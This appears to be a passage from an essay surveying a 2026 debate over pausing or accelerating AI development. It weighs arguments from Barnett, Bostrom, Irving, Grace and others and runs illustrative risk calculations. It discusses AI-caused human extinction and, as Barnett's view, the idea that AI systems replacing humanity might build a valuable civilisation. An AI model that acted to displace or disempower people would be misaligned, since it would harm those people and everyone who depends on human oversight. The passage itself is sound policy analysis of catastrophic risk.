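Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI development mainly because it would benefit billions of people alive today through quicker medical progress, greater prosperity and more varied products. The deaths that delay would cause are central to his case. He doesn't claim the risk is zero, but he wants people to weigh it against those deaths.

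His disagreement with longtermists may not be only over values, because changing his objective might not change his verdict. He thinks effects over billions of years are too uncertain to guide the decision, and he points out that people rarely try to use them in other areas of policy. Someone could care fully about future generations and still agree with him if they had no idea whether a delay would help those generations.

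Barnett also questions whether human extinction caused by AI would mean an empty future, since the AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation. If that civilisation had great value, avoiding catastrophe would matter less on the impersonal view, although it would matter just as much to the people who died. A longtermist who appealed only to values might have to persuade him that a human future is worth far more than an AI one.

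The argument for acceleration is strongest when the risk is low or safety progress is slow. With Irving's 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, a person who counted only life-years would wait more than nine years. Anyone who supports acceleration for the sake of people now alive therefore needs a view on how large the risk is, even if they give no weight to the distant future.

### Whether a pause would lower the risk

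All these comparisons assume that waiting makes a launch safer. If a pause makes the launch more dangerous, a planner who minimises the probability of an AI catastrophe may reject the pause along with everyone else.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or continue in secret. A government might exempt its military, which would shift work towards destructive uses and reduce public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends, before society has adapted to weaker systems. An agreement might collapse into accusations of cheating, or a recession might make countries more hostile to each other. A pause that comes too early could leave people unwilling to support another when they need it.

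Two illustrative calculations show how large these effects would have to be for a pause to increase the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk, and each of three years of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, bringing it down to 14.6%. If accumulated chips and algorithms multiplied the risk at the end of the pause by more than 1.37, it would be back above 20%. Alternatively, suppose a less careful developer might launch a system with a 40% risk during the pause. The pause would then increase the overall risk if the chance of that launch were above about 21%.

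Nobody has measured either effect, so advocates of a pause mostly reply by changing its design. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, have its staff work on alignment and products in the meantime, and resume if its rivals don't follow. This limits how far a careless rival can get ahead, and the company can define the pause to suit its own teams. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. The pause might also be short, since Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months.

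A company that stopped small experiments as well as large training runs would slow its own progress on algorithms, but not the improvement of chips elsewhere. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover both, but it would need much stronger enforcement, which increases the danger of permanent global control. Bostrom accepts that an international agreement with effective inspections could close the military loophole, but he thinks it would be more likely than a company's own pause to become permanent.

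Amodei agrees with Bostrom that a pause can come too early. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology, but that current models can teach researchers a great deal. Mowshowitz adds that governments will design worse rules if they wait for an emergency, so preparing now makes a badly run pause less likely.

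Even people who want a global pause disagree about how to get one. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a pause but opposes a strategy of persuading individual companies to stop and raise awareness. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that stopping is the obvious first response when you may be building something that could kill everyone. This dispute is partly about what works and partly about whether taking part is wrong in itself, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle the second question.

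### Would a pause end?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably mean never building superintelligence, which would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Progress depends on a flood of investment, and once investors lose confidence it may be very hard to restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the chance of an extremely long halt is low, because people won't forget a technology that could do so much good. She compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

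How much this disagreement matters depends on the objective. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best pause for people now alive raises their life expectancy by less than one year, whereas a permanent ban would cut it from about 1,120 years to 40. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the pause becoming permanent is therefore enough to make it not worthwhile. For a planner who cares only about humanity's survival and assumes a 0.1% yearly background hazard, the best pause raises the chance of success from 80% to 96.2%. That planner could accept up to about a 17% chance of the pause becoming permanent, assuming a permanent ban would make eventual failure certain.

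At a 50% launch risk, the planner acting for people now alive could accept about a 24% chance that the pause would never end. Someone who thinks Grace is too confident could therefore still support a pause if they shared Irving's estimate of the danger.
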